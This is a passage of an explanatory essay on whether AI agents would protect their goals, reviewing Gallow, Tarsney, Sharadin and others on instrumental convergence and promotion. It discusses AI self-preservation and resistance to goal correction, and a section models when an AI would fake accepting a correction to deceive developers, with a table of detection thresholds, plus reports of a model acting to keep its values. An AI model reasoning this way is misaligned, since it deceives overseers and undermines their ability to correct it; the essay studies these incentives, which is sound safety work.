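Gallow gives a case in which letting one's desires change is clearly best. Sia wants to push the left button as often as possible. Pushing it makes her want only to push the right button, and pushing that one makes her want to push the left again. Over 100 turns, she can push the left button 50 times by letting her desires alternate. If she refused to let them change, she could never push it.

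Gallow finds biases towards keeping one's desires, towards actions that leave less to chance and towards actions that allow more choices later. He finds none towards survival, better thinking, technology or resources. Of Bostrom's five instrumental goals, goal-content integrity has the longest list of acknowledged exceptions, yet it holds up best in this analysis. Gallow doesn't claim that agents will keep their desires in *most* decisions, because he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent could face.

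### Replies to Gallow

A reader of the draft objected that more control over the future would help with the vast majority of random goals, so most agents would begin by improving their technology or gathering resources. Gallow replied that two opposing biases apply here. More plans may include such an early step, but those plans may also leave more to chance. He said he didn't know which bias would be stronger in the reader's example.

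The reader then argued that comparing individual plans hides the convergence, even where neither bias applies. Suppose an agent is equally likely to want a dial as high as possible or as low as possible. It can turn the dial one notch either way, or improve its technology first and then turn it ten notches either way. If we compare any two of these four plans, each is equally likely to be the better one, yet the best of the four always begins with improving technology. But these desires aren't random in Gallow's sense, because learning how much the agent likes one position of the dial tells us a lot about how much it likes the others.

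In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) also thinks Gallow is too pessimistic about convergence. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. But without knowing an agent's final goals, an observer often can't say which of two options gives it more power, so the idea may predict little. It predicts more about agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Those are also the agents that Miller and colleagues expect to keep their goals.

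Tarsney's framework can't itself test goal protection, because when he calculates how good a position is for an agent, he assumes that the agent will keep maximizing the same utility function after reaching it. If the agent may have changed its goals by then, the position could be worth much less by the original utility function, as with the factory that the paperclip maker might one day use for staples.

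Cappelen and colleagues accept that Gallow's results weaken some of the traditional arguments, at least for observers who know nothing about an AI's goals. They suggest strengthening the arguments by assuming more about the AI's circumstances. People might constantly destroy AIs and replace them with better models, take what the AIs produce, and frustrate most of their goals. They argue that an AI's desire for power or survival would then be more likely to lead to catastrophe.

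This reply works better for survival than for goal protection. An AI that faces constant replacement has a stronger reason to want to survive, but also to trade away part of its goal for a promise of safety. If people would replace it regardless of its goal, it would gain nothing from such a trade. So goal protection depends on both how hostile people are to the AI and whether that hostility depends on its goals.

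A more basic limitation of random sampling is that developers train AI systems for particular purposes. Gallow grants that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. If training produces many systems that value their own values, or many that want to accept correction, the two-thirds figure does not apply to them.

### What it takes to promote a goal

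Another challenge concerns what it means for an action to help with a goal, which philosophers call *promoting* the goal. On a widely held view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it would promote one of the agent's goals. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's conclusions fail on the available accounts of promotion.

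Sharadin treats promotion as a comparison between two actions. This avoids a problem with the most obvious account, on which an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more likely than some baseline would. Suppose the baseline is doing nothing, and Artie will get a job only if he does nothing. Doing nothing is then the only way to promote his goal, but it can't be more likely to succeed than itself. On Sharadin's account, doing nothing *rather than* pestering the employer promotes Artie's goal.

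Instrumental reasons then also become reasons to do one thing rather than another, which makes some of them sound less alarming. Whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by eating people than by eating poison. But it would be misleading to say he has a reason to eat people, because he will hardly ever have to choose between the two. Similarly, an AI may have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources rather than none, but it could usually choose a moderate amount, which would serve many goals just as well. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum is no more likely to get it with a million dollars than with one.

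Sharadin objects to the claim that agents will pursue resources. His objection has less force against goal protection because an offer to change the agent's goal specifies the options to compare. When an engineer proposes a switch to staples, the paperclip maker compares keeping its current goal, U, with adopting the staple goal, U', and only keeping U leads to paperclips. The current-goal test therefore already has the form Sharadin recommends.

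His account also makes the exceptions easy to describe. An agent can have a reason to keep U rather than want staples, and also a reason to share U with its programmers rather than be switched off. These reasons don't conflict because they apply to different choices. But we can no longer say without qualification that the agent has a reason to keep its goal.

On the other account Sharadin considers, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world fit the goal better. Counting another grain of sand promotes the goal of counting them all, but having more money doesn't promote the goal of buying gum, because it doesn't make the world fit that goal any better. Likewise, keeping U doesn't itself make any paperclips. But Sharadin allows that a goal may require certain means, and keeping U will often be necessary for making paperclips. He also notes that defenders of this account usually combine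 it with one based on probability.

A defender of Bostrom can reply that the dangerous goals are open-ended ones, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, and that more resources always help with those. Sharadin answers that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended. Even for those that are, *pursuing* vast resources may be worse than pursuing moderate ones, although *having* them would be better, because the attempt is harder and can fail disastrously.

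The same distinction limits an agent's reason to protect its goals. An agent that wants one stick of gum needs to protect that goal only until it gets the gum. An agent calculating pi has a reason to protect its goal for as long as it runs. But if it can do so only by fighting its developers, it may expect to calculate more digits by giving them some of its computing time instead.

### Accepting correction or pretending to

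Developers who discover that an AI has a bad goal will want to change it. Goal-content integrity suggests that the AI would prevent this if it could, but the exceptions show that it might accept a correction if accepting served its present goal better than refusing. That depends on how much of the goal the correction would preserve and what the developers would do if the AI refused.

It might also pretend to accept, as the AGI considered doing in its bargain with its programmers. Suppose it will make 100 paperclips if it pretends successfully and none if the developers find out, which has probability *d*. If a real correction would leave it a share *s* of its goal, it does better by really changing only if

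*d* > 1 − *s*

| What the correction leaves of the old goal | Paperclips after a real change | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | Above 10% |
| 50% | 50 | Above 50% |
| 10% | 10 | Above 90% |
| Nothing | 0 | Even certain detection only makes it indifferent |

Occasional inspections are enough to support a small correction. But developers who find a dangerous goal would want to remove it completely, and no bargain based on inspection alone will make the AI prefer that. They could offer something in return, such as making 20 paperclips themselves if the change is real. The AI would then prefer a real change if the chance of detection were above 80%. But it would have to trust the developers to make the paperclips after it had stopped caring whether they did, so the developers would now have to make their promise credible.

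A real change of goals is more attractive when people can see what an AI's goals are, because that raises *d*. If nobody can see what an AI wants, it can't earn trust by changing and there is no risk of discovery, so the reason to change disappears. Thorstad notes that even current systems remain hard to interpret despite recent advances, and that an agent with misaligned goals may have incentives to deceive people about them.

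An AI that wanted to bargain would have reasons to make itself easier to inspect. Miller and colleagues predict that many AGIs would try to make their goal changes credible, choose utility functions that others can easily check, and guard against reverting to old ones. These would also be convergent instrumental goals, so the exceptions add to Bostrom's list as well as qualifying goal-content integrity. But an AI that planned to deceive people would also want its goal changes to look credible, so developers can't treat an AI's eagerness to be inspected as proof that its goals have changed.

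An AI's incentives will also shift as it becomes more capable. It may be better at avoiding detection and more likely to survive if it openly refuses a correction, both of which make it less willing to accept one. But if an earlier correction has really changed its goal by then, it will protect the new goal as it once protected the old one. That is good if the correction was right, but if the developers made a mistake, they will have to overcome the AI's resistance to fix it, unless the new goal also made the AI corrigible.

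None of this shows how far an AI would go to resist a change to its goals. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that an AI would pursue something from the claim that it would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity, and argues that the leading arguments don't establish the second. Depending on what else it values, an AI might object to a change, or even refuse to help with it, without being willing to harm anyone to prevent it.

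Evidence from language models so far points in both directions. Cappelen and colleagues cite tests in which a frontier model, after being told that its core values would change, acted in ways that favoured keeping its existing ones. In experiments on goal drift in language model agents, however, *Technical Report* (2025) found that the longer models had spent in an intermediate phase of the task, the further their stated goals moved from the one in their instructions, usually towards a mixture of that goal and a competing one. Those experiments used older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a goal in a model's instructions may not be a final goal. Neither result settles whether a model that favours its present values does so as a means of achieving something or for its own sake. The ten-point scale of self-preservation in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) can't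 separate the two, because it covers efforts to keep running as well as efforts to keep one's values, and counts practical, emotional and ethical appeals alike. A more informative test would be to tell the model that another system will achieve everything its values call for, and then see whether it still objects to losing them.
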